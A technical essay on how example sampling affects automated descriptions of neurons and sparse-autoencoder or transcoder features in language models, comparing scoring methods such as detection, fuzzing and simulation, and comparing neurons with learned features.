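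Neurons also differ in how large their activations get. If the cutoff for a token is 3, a neuron that never exceeds 2 is dropped even at its peak, while one that sometimes reaches 50 is kept at an activation of 4. The cutoff can therefore keep activations that are low for a particular neuron, where it may have other meanings. In the sort evaluations of Shabalin and Piotrowski, neurons matched transcoder features on top examples but did worse on examples from across the range.

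### A few large effects and many small ones

According to Top Impact, most of a neuron's effect comes from outside its top list, and much of it comes from fairly ordinary activations. Yet the pruned models work well with only the strongest activations for each token. These results are compatible because Top Impact adds up effects measured one at a time, while pruning removes many weak activations together.

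Suppose 64 neurons each add a vector of length 0.5 to a layer's output, and 9,936 others each add one of length 0.01, all in unrelated directions. If someone ablates the neurons one at a time and adds up the lengths of the changes, the weak neurons account for 99 out of 131, or 76%. But the weak neurons' contributions mostly cancel when added together. Their sum has a length of about 0.01 × √9,936, or 1, while the sum for the strong neurons has a length of about 0.5 × √64, or 4. The strong neurons therefore supply 94% of the output, measured by squared length.

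Real weak activations could matter more than this if many of them push the output in the same direction. The two experiments also used different kinds of network, so they don't give one figure for how much of a neuron's effect lies near its peak. A direct comparison would use one language model, ablate all activations below the per-token cutoff in one run and all those above it in another, and then repeat both runs for one neuron at a time. The runs on all neurons would measure the combined effects, and the single-neuron runs would measure the individual effects that Top Impact adds up.

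Existing results support choosing examples with strong activations over weak ones, but they don't support preferring the very strongest to other strong ones. A researcher who cares only about activations that drive predictions could sample at random from the tokens on which a neuron survives pruning. This would exclude the weakest activations, where interference is most likely, and draw from hundreds of times as many tokens as a list of the top forty.

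## Comparing sampling schemes for automatically written descriptions

Most people read a description of a unit that a language model wrote from a few dozen examples, and never look at the unit's activations themselves. To test whether different examples would have produced a better description, one can change only the examples given to the model and score the resulting descriptions on the same held-out inputs.

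### OpenAI's top excerpts and simulation scores

Later work followed the pattern of OpenAI's 2023 study of GPT-2 neurons. According to *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), which reuses the study's data, GPT-4 wrote each description from five excerpts, all from the top of the neuron's activation range. Bau Lab's course notes give the number as twenty. The prompt, reprinted in *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025), lists every token of an excerpt with its activation, rescaled to run from 0 to 10, and asks for a one-sentence summary. It also tells GPT-4 that each neuron "looks for some particular thing", which would discourage it from reporting two meanings even if the excerpts contained both.

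*Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* reports that showing GPT-4 more excerpts made little difference to the scores, and that including weaker activations lowered them. How strongly this supports using top-activating examples depends on how the scoring worked. A simulation score is the correlation between predicted and real activations, so it depends on which excerpts are in the test. Paulo and colleagues describe the usual choice as a "top-and-random" mix of the strongest excerpts and random ones. They note that the extra top excerpts bias the score but make it less noisy when the test is small, as it usually is because simulation takes a lot of compute.

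The constructed unit with two concepts shows how large this bias can be. Concept A activates the unit at about 8, and concept B, which causes 95% of the firings, activates it at about 4. Suppose a simulator is given the description "A" and predicts 8 on every A token and zero on everything else. If the test consists of five top excerpts, which contain only A, and five excerpts on which the unit is silent, the correlation between predicted and actual activations is close to 1.

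Now suppose the test has twenty excerpts drawn at random from those that activate the unit, with one A token, nineteen B tokens and more than a thousand tokens at zero. Because almost all values are zero, the correlation is close to

Σxy / √(Σx² Σy²) = 64 / √(64 × 368) ≈ 0.42,

where x is the predicted activation and y the real one. The score has fallen by more than half. It is still generous for a description with 5% recall, because the A token contributes 64 to the sum of squared activations and each B token only 16. On unrestricted random text the correlation would usually be undefined, since every real activation would be zero.

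OpenAI's result therefore shows that top excerpts are good for writing descriptions that predict strong activations. Even by that standard, the descriptions scored only 0.15 on average. OpenAI acknowledges that the vast majority scored poorly and that people wrote better ones than GPT-4.

Huang and colleagues checked the most confident of these descriptions in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023). They compared each description with the inputs that activate the neuron, and also tested whether changing the neuron's activation affects how the model handles the concept described. Paulo and colleagues cite this work as evidence that existing scores poorly predict the effect of intervening on a neuron.

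A good simulation score may not depend on the description. If every test excerpt had its strongest token in the middle, a simulator could score well by always predicting a peak there. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) uses a control for shortcuts like this. It trains a small text model to predict which tokens activate a feature, once with the description and once with a blank in its place. If the two versions do equally well on new features, the description isn't improving the predictions.

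Activating examples do not show GPT-4 which inputs leave the neuron inactive, so its description may be too broad however they are chosen. OpenAI raised the descriptions' scores by asking GPT-4 for possible counterexamples, running them through the model being studied, and having GPT-4 revise the description based on the resulting activations.

### Detection, fuzzing and embedding scores

Paulo and colleagues wanted tests cheap enough to cover a feature's whole activation range. They use three in their comparison of sampling schemes.

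**Detection** asks a judge model which passages activate the feature. The judge sees the description and five shuffled passages at a time, and answers yes or no for each. If the test has equal numbers of activating and non-activating passages, the accuracy is

(R + S) / 2,

where R is the share of activating passages that the judge accepts and S is the share of non-activating passages that it rejects. R estimates the description's recall. A judge that always says yes has an R of 1 and an S of 0, which gives an accuracy of 0.5, the same as guessing.

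In **fuzzing**, the test that Heap and colleagues used on random networks, the judge decides whether the marked tokens in each passage fit the description. In passages that activate the feature, the marks are on the tokens where it fires. In the other passages, the same proportion of tokens is marked at random, according to Neuronpedia, a public website of features and their descriptions.

**Embedding** scoring uses a small text model instead of a judge. The model turns the description and each passage into vectors, and the score is the probability that a random activating passage is more similar to the description than a random non-activating one. The chance level is again 0.5.

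These scores can differ sharply for the same description. Paulo and colleagues give the example of a feature that fires on "is" in phrases such as "this is needed because". Its description, about verbs that link a subject to additional information, scores 0.90 on fuzzing because the marked verbs fit it, but only 0.43 on detection because almost any passage contains such verbs. The description of another feature, for web addresses with query parameters, scores 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. The judge can easily recognize a marked address, but a simulator has to predict which parts of the address activate the feature.

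Across 800 descriptions, fuzzing scores had a rank correlation of 0.75 with simulation scores, compared with 0.44 for detection and 0.28 for embedding. A result found with simulation scores is therefore more likely to hold for fuzzing than for detection or embedding.

Detection and fuzzing need 17,000 to 20,000 input tokens to test a description on 100 passages. Simulation needs about 105,000 when it can use the model's token probabilities and about 500,000 when it can't. Embedding needs only 4,000. Using fewer tokens per description lets a researcher test passages from the middle and bottom of the activation range as well as the top.

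### Top, random and quantile examples compared

Paulo and colleagues compared three sampling schemes on more than 500 features from the larger of their two SAEs for Gemma 2 9B. Llama 3.1 70B described each feature from forty activating examples, which were either the strongest ones, a random sample of all activating inputs, or a sample from separate quantiles. The same model judged the descriptions. For each feature, the test used 100 non-activating examples and 100 activating ones, ten from each decile of the sorted activations.

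The table gives the median score for each scheme, with the range of the middle half of the features in parentheses.

| Score | Random examples | Quantile examples | Top-activating examples | No examples (a random description) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.76 (0.68–0.86) | 0.77 (0.69–0.87) | 0.73 (0.64–0.83) | 0.51 (0.45–0.57) |
| Detection | 0.74 (0.62–0.84) | 0.74 (0.64–0.85) | 0.72 (0.62–0.82) | 0.51 (0.45–0.58) |
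| Embedding | 0.66 (0.56–0.78) | 0.68 (0.57–0.80) | 0.70 (0.58–0.80) | 0.51 (0.44–0.57) |

Paulo and colleagues write that random and quantile sampling "significantly improved" the scores compared with top examples. They report no significance test, and the interquartile ranges of the scores overlap almost completely. The embedding scores are higher with top examples.

The overlap is less of a problem than it looks, because the ranges in parentheses show how much features differ from each other and not how uncertain the medians are. If the scores are roughly normal, the standard error of a median over 500 features is about 0.008 for fuzzing and 0.009 for the other two, which makes it 0.011 to 0.013 for the difference between two medians. That gives the following rough comparison:

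| Comparison | Difference in medians | In standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing, quantile over top | +0.04 | 3.7 |
| Fuzzing, random over top | +0.03 | 2.8 |
| Detection, either over top | +0.02 | 1.6–1.7 |
| Embedding, quantile over top | −0.02 | −1.5 |
| Embedding, random over top | −0.04 | −3.1 |

This treats the schemes as if they had been tested on different features. A paired test on the same features would probably be more sensitive, and rounding could change each difference by up to 0.01. Still, broad sampling's advantage in fuzzing is unlikely to be due to chance, while its advantage in detection could be. The advantage of top examples over random ones in embedding scores is about as unlikely to be due to chance as the fuzzing result.

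"Significantly" would be misleading if it meant a large improvement. A difference of 0.04 in fuzzing accuracy is eight more correct answers out of 200. In the same study, showing the explainer forty examples instead of ten raised the fuzzing median from 0.73 to 0.76, and using the 70-billion-parameter Llama model to write the descriptions instead of the 8-billion one raised it from 0.70 to 0.76. The sampling scheme therefore matters about as much as the number of examples and somewhat less than the choice of explainer. (Going from forty examples to sixty did not help.)

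### Accuracy across the activation range

The averages combine two opposite effects. When Paulo and colleagues broke the scores down by decile, descriptions from top examples were the best at rejecting non-activating inputs but the worst at identifying activating inputs outside the strongest activations, especially in the lowest deciles. Descriptions from random and quantile samples also became less accurate on weaker activations, but the decline was less steep. Top examples therefore produce descriptions that match fewer inputs, both activating and non-activating.

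Which description scores higher then depends on the test. The next table uses invented figures to compare a broad description with a narrow one of the kind that top examples tend to produce.

| | Narrow | Broad |
|---|---|---|
| Non-activating inputs rejected | 88% | 80% |
| Activating inputs accepted, all deciles | 60% | 74% |
| Activating inputs accepted, top decile | 92% | 86% |
| Accuracy, all deciles | 74% | 77% |
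| Accuracy, top decile | 90% | 83% |

The narrow description scores 3 points lower when the test covers all deciles and 7 points higher when it covers only the top one. Paulo and colleagues likewise say their own result would not appear if they scored descriptions on only the most activating examples.

A test with ten examples from each decile favors an explainer that was given examples from each decile, but it is still fair. Every firing has the same chance of being in the test, so the share of activating inputs accepted estimates recall as defined earlier. This is the right measure for someone who wants to know what the unit's firings have in common. Someone who plans to use the unit as a detector with a high threshold should instead test descriptions on inputs above that threshold, where the narrow description may well be better.

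Interference makes scores on the lowest activation deciles harder to interpret. If the bottom fifth of a feature's firings are noise that no meaningful description could fit, the best achievable recall is about 80% and the best accuracy about 90%. A vague description could score higher on those deciles than an accurate one because it matches more text. We therefore can't tell how much of the fall in accuracy toward weak activations comes from descriptions that miss part of a feature's meaning and how much comes from meaningless firings.

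One plausible reason embedding scores favor top examples is that an embedding model mostly compares topics, so it does badly with descriptions of grammar or particular words. Paulo and colleagues mention a feature for "plus" and similar connecting words whose description scores 0.73 on simulation but 0.43 on embedding. Top examples tend to produce short, topical descriptions, which suit embedding scoring.

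The other reason is that embedding scores need no cutoff between yes and no. The invented unit from the twenty-word list, for example, fires on weekdays, months and cooking verbs. Given the description "names of weekdays", a detection judge should reject a passage about March. An embedding model might well rank that passage above one about a river, in which case the description isn't penalized for leaving out months. One could test this explanation by ranking passages by the detection judge's confidence that they fit the description, then scoring that ranking instead of the yes-or-no answers. If descriptions written from top examples then scored as well as those written from broad samples, the cutoff would be responsible for the gap.

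### The buffer feature and the food feature

A small difference between medians can also hide large differences for individual features, as two examples from Paulo and colleagues illustrate.

One feature in layer 8 fires most strongly on text about buffers. From its top examples, Llama described the concept of something that separates or protects one thing from another, including physical barriers, chemical buffers and data buffers. From examples across the range, it described words for separation in space or time, such as buffers and cushions, or colloquialisms such as "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy" (from the television series). The broad description scored 0.95 on fuzzing and 0.93 on detection, and the narrow one scored 0.80 and 0.74.

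The detection scores allow a rough estimate of recall, R. Since S can't exceed 1, R must be at least 48% (2 × 0.74 − 1) for the narrow description and 86% for the broad one. Random text is seldom about buffers, so for the narrow description S is probably close to 1 and R close to its minimum, which means the description written from the top examples fits only about half of the feature's firings.

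The feature may just respond to the string "buff", since "buffer", "buffs" and "Buffy" all begin with those four letters and the feature is in an early layer. In that case it is not polysemantic, with one meaning for protective barriers and another for a vampire slayer, and the top examples wrongly suggested a concept instead of a string. Passages about moats or shock absorbers would help to decide, because they should activate a feature for the concept but not one for the string.

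The other feature, in layer 32, shows the opposite failure. Given top examples, Llama described food and events that involve it, often with leftovers. Given random examples, it wrote that the tokens often come before or after prepositions, articles and words that signal possession or quantity, which is true of most English text. The food description scored 0.89 on both detection and fuzzing, while the description from random examples scored 0.54 and 0.57, barely above chance.

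A detection score of 0.89 requires R to be at least 78%. If the test covered all ten deciles, as in the main comparison, the judge accepted at least 78% of the feature's firings as being about food, including most of the weak ones. A random sample of forty would then contain about 31 or more such passages, so the explainer missed a theme that was in its sample. In that case, the result doesn't support the argument that weak activations are noise and drown out the real meaning, although it first appears to.

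Marking the tokens may have caused this. The explainer receives each passage with the activating tokens marked and their strengths listed. If many of the weaker firings are on words like "of" and "the" in sentences about food, an explainer that focuses on the marked words will describe prepositions and articles. The high fuzzing score doesn't rule this out, because inactive passages are rarely about food and the judge could often answer from the topic alone. Prompting the explainer to identify the topic of each passage before looking for a pattern in the marked words might let random sampling work for this feature too.

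Paulo and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate the two failures, so we can't infer from them how common each failure is. In the main text, they attribute overly broad descriptions to sampling from deciles, but their example of one comes from random sampling. Since the two schemes produce the same mixture of inputs on average, the risk is presumably about the same for both.

For some features, no choice of inputs would produce a good description. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes the model output words associated with reputation. It fires wherever such a word is likely to come next, and those contexts have little else in common, so its input-based description had a detection score of only 0.6. For features like this, they showed the explainer which next tokens became more likely when they increased the feature's activation. On average, features with lower fuzzing scores had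 slightly better output-based descriptions. A feature that scores low under every sampling scheme may therefore still have a meaning that can be described from its effect on the model's output.

### How many draws a single feature needs

Scores for individual features are very noisy, which makes it hard to tell which scheme suits a particular feature. Van der Ben and colleagues repeatedly redrew the activating examples and computed the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variance in scores that comes from stable differences between features. On Pythia-160M, it was 0.35 for fuzzing, 0.18 for detection and slightly below zero for simulation. The ten features with the highest detection scores on one draw overlapped with the top ten on another about as much as expected by chance, or less.

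If ρ is the intraclass correlation for one draw, the average of m draws has a reliability of

mρ / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

Fuzzing needs six draws to reach 0.75, which van der Ben and colleagues count as good, and detection needs fourteen. Averaging wouldn't bring simulation to that level, because its ρ is at or below zero. They used only 320,000 tokens of text per corpus, against 10 million in the study of sampling schemes, so larger set-ups may have less noise.

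This noise matters a great deal for a claim about one feature, but less for the medians of Paulo and colleagues, because most of it averages out over 500 features. The gap of 0.35 between the two detection scores for the food feature is large, and the descriptions explain it. A gap of 0.05 between two descriptions of one feature, after a single draw, would be very weak evidence that one is better.

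### Sampling in current pipelines

Many pipelines still generate descriptions from top examples. Boggust and colleagues compare two common methods as implemented on Neuronpedia. One follows OpenAI and uses the top five examples. The other follows Paulo and colleagues' prompt but gives the explainer the top twenty examples instead of a sample from the whole range of activations. Using only top examples did worse in two of the three tests Paulo and colleagues ran, so a researcher who cites them for descriptions made this way is relying on the weaker scheme in those tests.

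Boggust and colleagues also propose writing descriptions in a structured language called semantic regexes. The language has separate elements for an exact string, a word in any of its forms, and a category of meaning. A description can limit any of these to a context or join them with "or". The explainer writes these descriptions from the top ten examples.

Implementations also differ in which tokens they mark, which acts as a second round of sampling.

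| Method | Examples shown | Tokens marked or listed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's method on Neuronpedia | Top 5, 64 tokens each | All, with their activations |
| Paulo and colleagues' method on Neuronpedia | Top 20, 32 tokens each | Above 60% of the feature's maximum |
| Semantic regexes | Top 10, 32 tokens each | Above 30% of the feature's maximum |
| Paulo and colleagues' original | 40 from quantiles, 32 tokens each | Activating tokens, with their strengths |

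A cutoff at 60% of the maximum hides weak activations even when they occur in the chosen passages. In the twenty-word list, where the maximum is 10, only Tuesday, Friday, Monday and Thursday are above the cutoff. A cutoff at 30% would add March and October. The explainer could then detect the months, as long as they appeared in the same passages as the weekdays.

The average detection score on 520 GPT-2 features was 0.79 for the top-five method, 0.86 for the top-twenty method and 0.81 for semantic regexes, with GPT-4o-mini as both explainer and judge. The methods differ in prompt, format and number of examples, so we can't tell from these scores how much each difference contributes.

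The structured language offers a way to measure how much a description depends on the sample. Boggust and colleagues generated five descriptions for each of a small set of features, using a different random sample of activating examples for each description. Semantic regexes were identical in 33.6% of cases, compared with 12.2% for the top-five method and none for the top-twenty method. Much of this difference is probably due to wording. A typical description from the top-twenty method is 139 characters long and a typical regex is 41, so there are many more ways to phrase the former. The explainer's output is also partly random, so its descriptions would vary even if the examples stayed the same. Generating several descriptions from one fixed sample would show how much of the variation comes from this randomness.

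An "or" element should help describe units that have two meanings, and one regex does describe a feature as clothing or the name Ernest. But the explainer can only join meanings that appear in its examples, so "or" would probably help more with examples from the whole activation range. When a unit has many entangled meanings, the regexes become long, incoherent lists.

The inputs used to test descriptions also vary. Neuronpedia's fuzzing score draws activating passages from different quantiles, so it can penalize a narrow description written from top examples. Van der Ben and colleagues compute detection scores on top-activating passages and random inactive ones, which does not penalize narrow descriptions. EleutherAI says random inactive passages are a weak check on precision, which matters for broad descriptions. Harder inactive passages might reduce the advantage of broad sampling.

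Some recent pipelines combine the schemes. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* mixes top and quartile examples and gives the explainer up to thirty, half of them from the top quarter of the activating inputs.

For the constructed unit with interference, such a mixed sample would contain on average about 10 A tokens, 2 B tokens and 18 interference tokens. It would always include A, the strongest meaning, whereas thirty random draws would miss A 87% of the time. It would miss B slightly more often than random draws would, 11% of the time compared with 6%. Interference would still make up 60% of the sample, though the explainer could discount it if the prompt listed activation strengths.

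*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* uses the mixture to compare types of SAE, not sampling schemes, so its scores don't show whether the mixture produces better descriptions. The choice of models had a large effect on the scores. For the most important features of a standard SAE on Pythia-1.4B, the score was 0.551 when a Qwen model wrote the descriptions and a Mistral model judged them, and 0.669 when the two swapped roles. That gap is about three times the largest difference between sampling schemes in the study by Paulo and colleagues, although the two studies' scores are not strictly comparable.

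A researcher could also write one description from top examples and one from the whole range, then keep whichever scores better on new inputs. This would have chosen the broad description for the buffer feature and the narrow one for the food feature. However, it doubles the work of writing descriptions, and with scores this noisy, the choice will often come down to chance. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* includes a check for this, which splits the test passages in half many times and counts how often the two halves disagree about the best description. If they often disagree for a given feature, the researcher needs more test passages before choosing, or should keep both descriptions.

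## Comparing neurons with learned features at the peak and across the range

Researchers usually say that neurons are polysemantic and that learned features mostly have one meaning. Since a polysemantic neuron can seem to have one meaning in its top examples, the result of the comparison might depend on which activations people examine.

Learned features are also less specific at weak activations. In Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), a language model rated how well passages matched a feature's description. Passages that activated the feature most strongly matched very well, and the match worsened as activation fell. For example, a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge fired weakly on other San Francisco landmarks.

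Even so, learned features have generally done better than neurons in automated tests of interpretability, including those of Paulo and colleagues, and Shabalin and Piotrowski say this is largely why the field adopted them. But Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) found in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* that neurons could match learned dictionaries on standard benchmarks if only activations above a threshold counted. Much of the difference between neurons and learned features may therefore lie in their weak activations, which the threshold removes.

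### Sorting excerpts from two units

A sort evaluation can test this without anyone writing a description, so a poor explainer model can't affect the result. Shabalin and Piotrowski used one to compare neurons and transcoder features in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B:

1. Run the model over 10 million tokens and store each unit's activations. For neurons, keep only the k strongest on each token, and treat a neuron's positive and negative activations as two units.
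2. Pick two units of the same kind, A and B, and choose ten excerpts for each. An excerpt has up to 40 tokens around the token where the unit's activation peaks.
3. Take one more excerpt, the query, from either A or B.
4. Ask a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which unit the query belongs to. A judge that guesses is right half the time.
5. Run 500 trials for each set-up.

One set-up used top sampling to choose the ten excerpts, and the other used quantile sampling, taking one excerpt from each of ten groups.

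With top sampling, neurons scored about as well as the features of Gemma Scope, a public set of transcoders. With quantile sampling, they did noticeably worse than the features. The verdict on neurons therefore does depend on sampling, at least in this layer. (At 90% accuracy, 500 trials give a standard error of about 1.3 points, so "about as well" could still hide a difference of a few points.)

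A high score doesn't mean that a unit has only one meaning. Suppose a unit has s equally common meanings, and the judge answers correctly whenever at least one of the unit's ten excerpts has the same meaning as the query. Otherwise it guesses. Its accuracy is then

1 − ½(1 − 1/s)¹⁰.

| Meanings | Chance that an excerpt shares the query's meaning | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 99.9% | 99.95% |
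| 5 | 89% | 95% |
| 10 | 65% | 83% |
| 20 | 40% | 70% |

A unit with two clear meanings would get almost the same score as a unit with one, because each meaning would appear about five times among the ten excerpts. The judge may do even better because it can also choose A when the query looks nothing like B. The neurons' lower scores across the range therefore suggest either that they have many meanings or that many of their firings have no recognizable meaning. If 30% of firings had no recognizable meaning, for example, accuracy would be at most about 85%.

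The test can miss that a neuron has two meanings. Neuron 5039 in the same layer fires strongly on both "red" and "transparent", and a judge who saw examples of each could easily sort a new one. The corresponding Gemma Scope feature has the same two meanings, so learning a dictionary did not separate them in this case.

The test also doesn't check whether a unit's strong and weak activations have anything in common. One could check this by showing the judge ten top excerpts and taking the query from the middle of the range. This version would reveal a unit that had one meaning at the top and another in the middle, which the quantile version might miss.

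### Neurons fire more often than features

The two kinds of unit also differ in how much text they respond to. With k = 64, the average neuron unit survives pruning about 31,000 times in 10 million tokens. In the sparser Gemma Scope transcoder for this layer, 47 of 262,144 features are active on an average token, so the average feature fires on 0.018% of tokens, or about 1,800 times in 10 million. Ten quantile examples therefore represent about 17 times as many firings for a neuron as for a feature.

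A neuron or feature that fires more often will probably respond to more varied text. A fairer test would keep only each neuron's strongest 1,800 or so firings and sample from quantiles of those. If neurons then matched features, most of the gap would come from how often each unit fires, but if they still did worse, something about the units themselves would be responsible.

In this experiment, pruning removes most weak neuron activations before the quantile groups are formed, which shortens the range for neurons. Sampling every non-zero activation would presumably make neurons look worse. Transcoders also have thresholds that remove weak activations, but training sets them to suit each transcoder's features, while the neuron cutoff is the same for all neurons on a given token.

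Many transcoder features are also close copies of neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski call a feature a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder directions both closely match those of the same neuron. At a cosine similarity cutoff of 0.6, neuron features make up 8.9% of the dictionary in this layer but 64% of feature activations.

A neuron feature typically fires about a third as often as its neuron, and the neuron's activation usually predicts very well when the feature fires. The feature behaves much like the neuron with a higher threshold, so comparing the two largely means comparing two thresholds on nearly the same direction.

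The other features can't be explained this way, and what they represent in the model is less clear. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained two transcoders with 256,000 features each from different random starts, about 20,400 features appeared in both, and 12,600 of these were neuron features. They take this as evidence that neuron features are the most reliable part of a transcoder. But the result depends on the type of transcoder. With JumpReLU transcoders, which learn a threshold for each feature, about 67,000 features recurred but only about 13,000 were neuron features, so at least 54,000 recurring features had no close match among the neurons.

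### Word pairs that no neuron represents

Transcoder features have a clearer advantage with narrow concepts, such as the word pairs "social security" and "prime factors". Shabalin and Piotrowski started with pairs that occurred at least 3,000 times in a billion tokens of web text. They then chose the 1,500 whose words occurred together most often relative to chance, as measured by

log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))].

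For each pair, they collected 1,600 passages that contained it and 1,600 near misses, half with only the first word of the pair and half with only the second. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses the activations of one or more units, to tell the two sets apart. The score is the AUC, the probability that the probe ranks a random passage with the pair above a random near miss.

For the single unit that worked best on each pair, they also checked whether its top-activating example in web text contained the pair. The table gives the range of average AUCs over the first six layers, and the share of pairs that passed this check.

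| Model | Units | AUC, one unit | AUC, eight units | Pair in top example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | Neurons | 0.85–0.89 | 0.98–0.99 | 0.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Transcoder features | 0.96–0.99 | 0.99–1.00 | 75.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B | Neurons | 0.95–0.96 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B | Transcoder features | 0.98–0.99 | 1.00 | 21.7% |

The paper's main text gives a mean AUC of 0.988 for neurons, which is close to the results for eight Gemma neurons and well above those for one. These results raise the question of how eight neurons can detect a pair almost perfectly when none of them represents it, and the separate question of how a single neuron can do fairly well when its top example is about something else.

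A probe can use two neurons to detect a pair of words even if neither neuron's top examples include the pair. Suppose one neuron has an activation of 1 when the first word is present, and the other has an activation of 1 when the second word is present. Their sum is 2 for the pair and 1 for inputs with only one of the words, so a probe can separate the two cases perfectly.

A single neuron's AUC depends on which passages the test includes. A neuron that responds only to the second word would have an AUC of 0.75, because its activation on the full phrase would be higher than on half of the near misses and equal to its activation on the rest. The best Gemma neurons do better than that, so they must carry some information about the combination. But suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 on "social security", 1 on the near misses and 20 on recipes. Its AUC would be perfect because the test contains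 no recipes, even though its top examples would all be recipes.

Here, weak activations provide information that is missing from a list of top examples. That doesn't make "social security" one of the neuron's meanings in any useful sense, because someone who used the neuron to search ordinary text for the word pair would mostly find recipes. Shabalin and Piotrowski acknowledge that probing can select neurons that are merely correlated with a concept and represent something else at their highest activations.

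A high AUC is also weak evidence that a learned feature represents the pair. A second Qwen transcoder, trained in a more standard way, had similar AUCs to the one in the table, but only 2.6% of its chosen features had the pair in their top example. The transcoder in the table, which did better, was trained so that shorter versions of its dictionary also had to work on their own. So learned features can also miss narrow concepts, and how often they do depends heavily on training.

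Some neurons do better than those in the table. Gemma 4 26B-A4B is a mixture-of-experts model, which has many groups of neurons and uses only a few groups for each token. Of the neurons chosen from these groups, 20.1% had the pair in their top example, almost as high a share as for the better Qwen transcoder. Having more units to choose from, each used on less text, may matter more than whether the units are neurons or learned features.

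On a broader set of 113 classification tasks, covering subjects such as sentiment, code and factual recall, neurons did better than learned features. In Gemma 3 4B, with one unit per task, the average AUC was 0.877 for neurons and 0.849 for transcoder features. Neurons scored higher on 70 tasks, features scored higher on 18, and the other 25 were ties. The same pattern held for the other models.

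Weak activations probably contribute to the neurons' lead over learned features in probing. A neuron gives a graded value on nearly every input, while a learned feature outputs zero on most of them, so a probe trained on features has fewer nonzero values to use. One could test this by setting each neuron's weaker activations to zero until it fired as rarely as a feature, and retraining the probes. If the neurons lost their lead, it would have come from activations that a list of top-activating examples never shows.

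### Comparing whole distributions

Comparing all of a unit's activations on different classes of text also avoids relying on a few examples. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison with SAEs for Gemma-2-2B. The units it calls neurons are coordinates of the model's hidden state, as in the earlier range experiments by Haider and colleagues, so the results don't apply directly to the MLP neurons above.

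They first took the 80 units with the highest average activation for each class and measured what share were common to all classes. For parts of speech, the share was about 38% for the coordinates and 18% for an SAE with 16,000 features. A larger SAE had less overlap on all five datasets.

This count ignores how strongly a shared unit responds to each class, so they also defined a separability score. For k classes, let f_c be the distribution of a unit's activations on class c and M the average of these distributions. The score is

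√{[H(M) − (1/k) Σ H(f_c)] / log₂ k},

where H is entropy, a measure in bits of how spread out a distribution is. The score is 0 if the unit responds to every class in the same way and 1 if the distributions don't overlap at all.

| Dataset | Model coordinates | SAE, 16,000 features | SAE, 65,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 0.343 | 0.539 | 0.600 |
| AG-News | 0.366 | 0.650 | 0.709 |
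| Emotions | 0.322 | 0.431 | 0.446 |
| DBPedia | 0.405 | 0.621 | 0.680 |
| Named entities | 0.308 | 0.581 | 0.621 |

The square root makes the scores harder to interpret. A squared score is the fraction of the class information that the unit's activation provides. Identifying one of the four AG-News classes takes 2 bits, so a unit with a score of 0.366 provides about 0.27 bits, and one with a score of 0.709 provides about 1 bit, nearly four times as much.

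However, the score may favor units that rarely fire. Fereidouni and colleagues give a unit the maximum score of 1 if all its activations come from one class. If a feature fires on only two news stories, for reasons unrelated to their class, there is a 25% chance that both belong to the same class and the feature gets a perfect score. Even when they belong to different classes, the two estimated distributions will hardly overlap unless the activations happen to be close. Features in a larger SAE tend to fire more rarely, so this could also explain part of its lead over the smaller one.

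A good control would be to shuffle the class labels and recalculate the scores. Any remaining separation would be due to small samples, and subtracting it would give a better comparison. The difference in the table is large enough that SAEs may well keep some advantage after this correction.

An intervention experiment in the same study is evidence that the difference is real. Fereidouni and colleagues tried to remove one class from the model while leaving the others intact. Their method takes each activation within 2.5 standard deviations of the target class's mean activation and multiplies it by 1 − p, where p is the estimated probability that a value of that size comes from the target class. If p is 0.75, for example, an activation of 4 becomes 1.

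Selectivity here is the drop in accuracy on the target class minus the average drop on the other classes. On DBPedia it was 11 percentage points for the coordinates and 40 for the larger SAE in the table. Across four SAEs, five datasets and two measures, the SAE did better in 38 of 40 comparisons. When the intervention instead set the chosen units to zero whatever their activation, the SAE did better in only 19 of 40. The advantage of learned features therefore depended on using the strength of each activation.

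### Inputs that a learned feature misses

Examples that activate a feature can make it look more reliable than it is, because they don't show where it fails to activate. Feature absorption is one known cause of these failures. Suppose a model represents both "animal" and "dog". Every dog is an animal, so a dog should activate both features. But an SAE can activate one feature instead of two by learning one for dogs and another for all animals except dogs.

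If dogs make up 30% of the animals mentioned in a corpus, the second feature will fire on the other 70%. These will include cats, horses and birds, so a reader will naturally describe the feature as "animals". That description fits every example that activates the feature, so its recall is perfect, but its precision is only 70%. Reading the whole activation range wouldn't reveal the problem, because mentions of dogs don't activate the feature at any level.

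Absorption is more common in some dictionaries than in others. Shabalin and Piotrowski report that it doesn't appear in their transcoders by default, although some changes to training can cause it. But they also mention that when they group a neuron's activations by theme, transcoder features tend not to fire on all the examples in a group. Features may therefore fail to fire on suitable inputs even without absorption.

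When a neuron feature fires a third as often as its neuron, it might be leaving out unrelated inputs, which would make it cleaner, or inputs that fit its own meaning. Firing rates alone can't distinguish these cases. A researcher could do so by collecting tokens on which the neuron is strongly active but the feature is inactive, and checking how many fit the feature's description.

### Training features to fire more often

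Sampling can also affect which features an SAE learns during training. In *Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs*, Oozeer, Prakash and colleagues (2025) worry that BatchTopK SAEs turn training into an "activation lottery". Because these SAEs keep only the strongest activations in each batch, features with rare but very strong activations could crowd out those that fire moderately and more often.

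Their alternative, SampledSAE, first scores every feature over the batch, then applies the usual selection only to the highest-scoring ones. One of the scores is the square root of the sum of squared activations. They say this favors a feature with an activation of 10 on half of the tokens over one with an activation of 100 on 5% of them.

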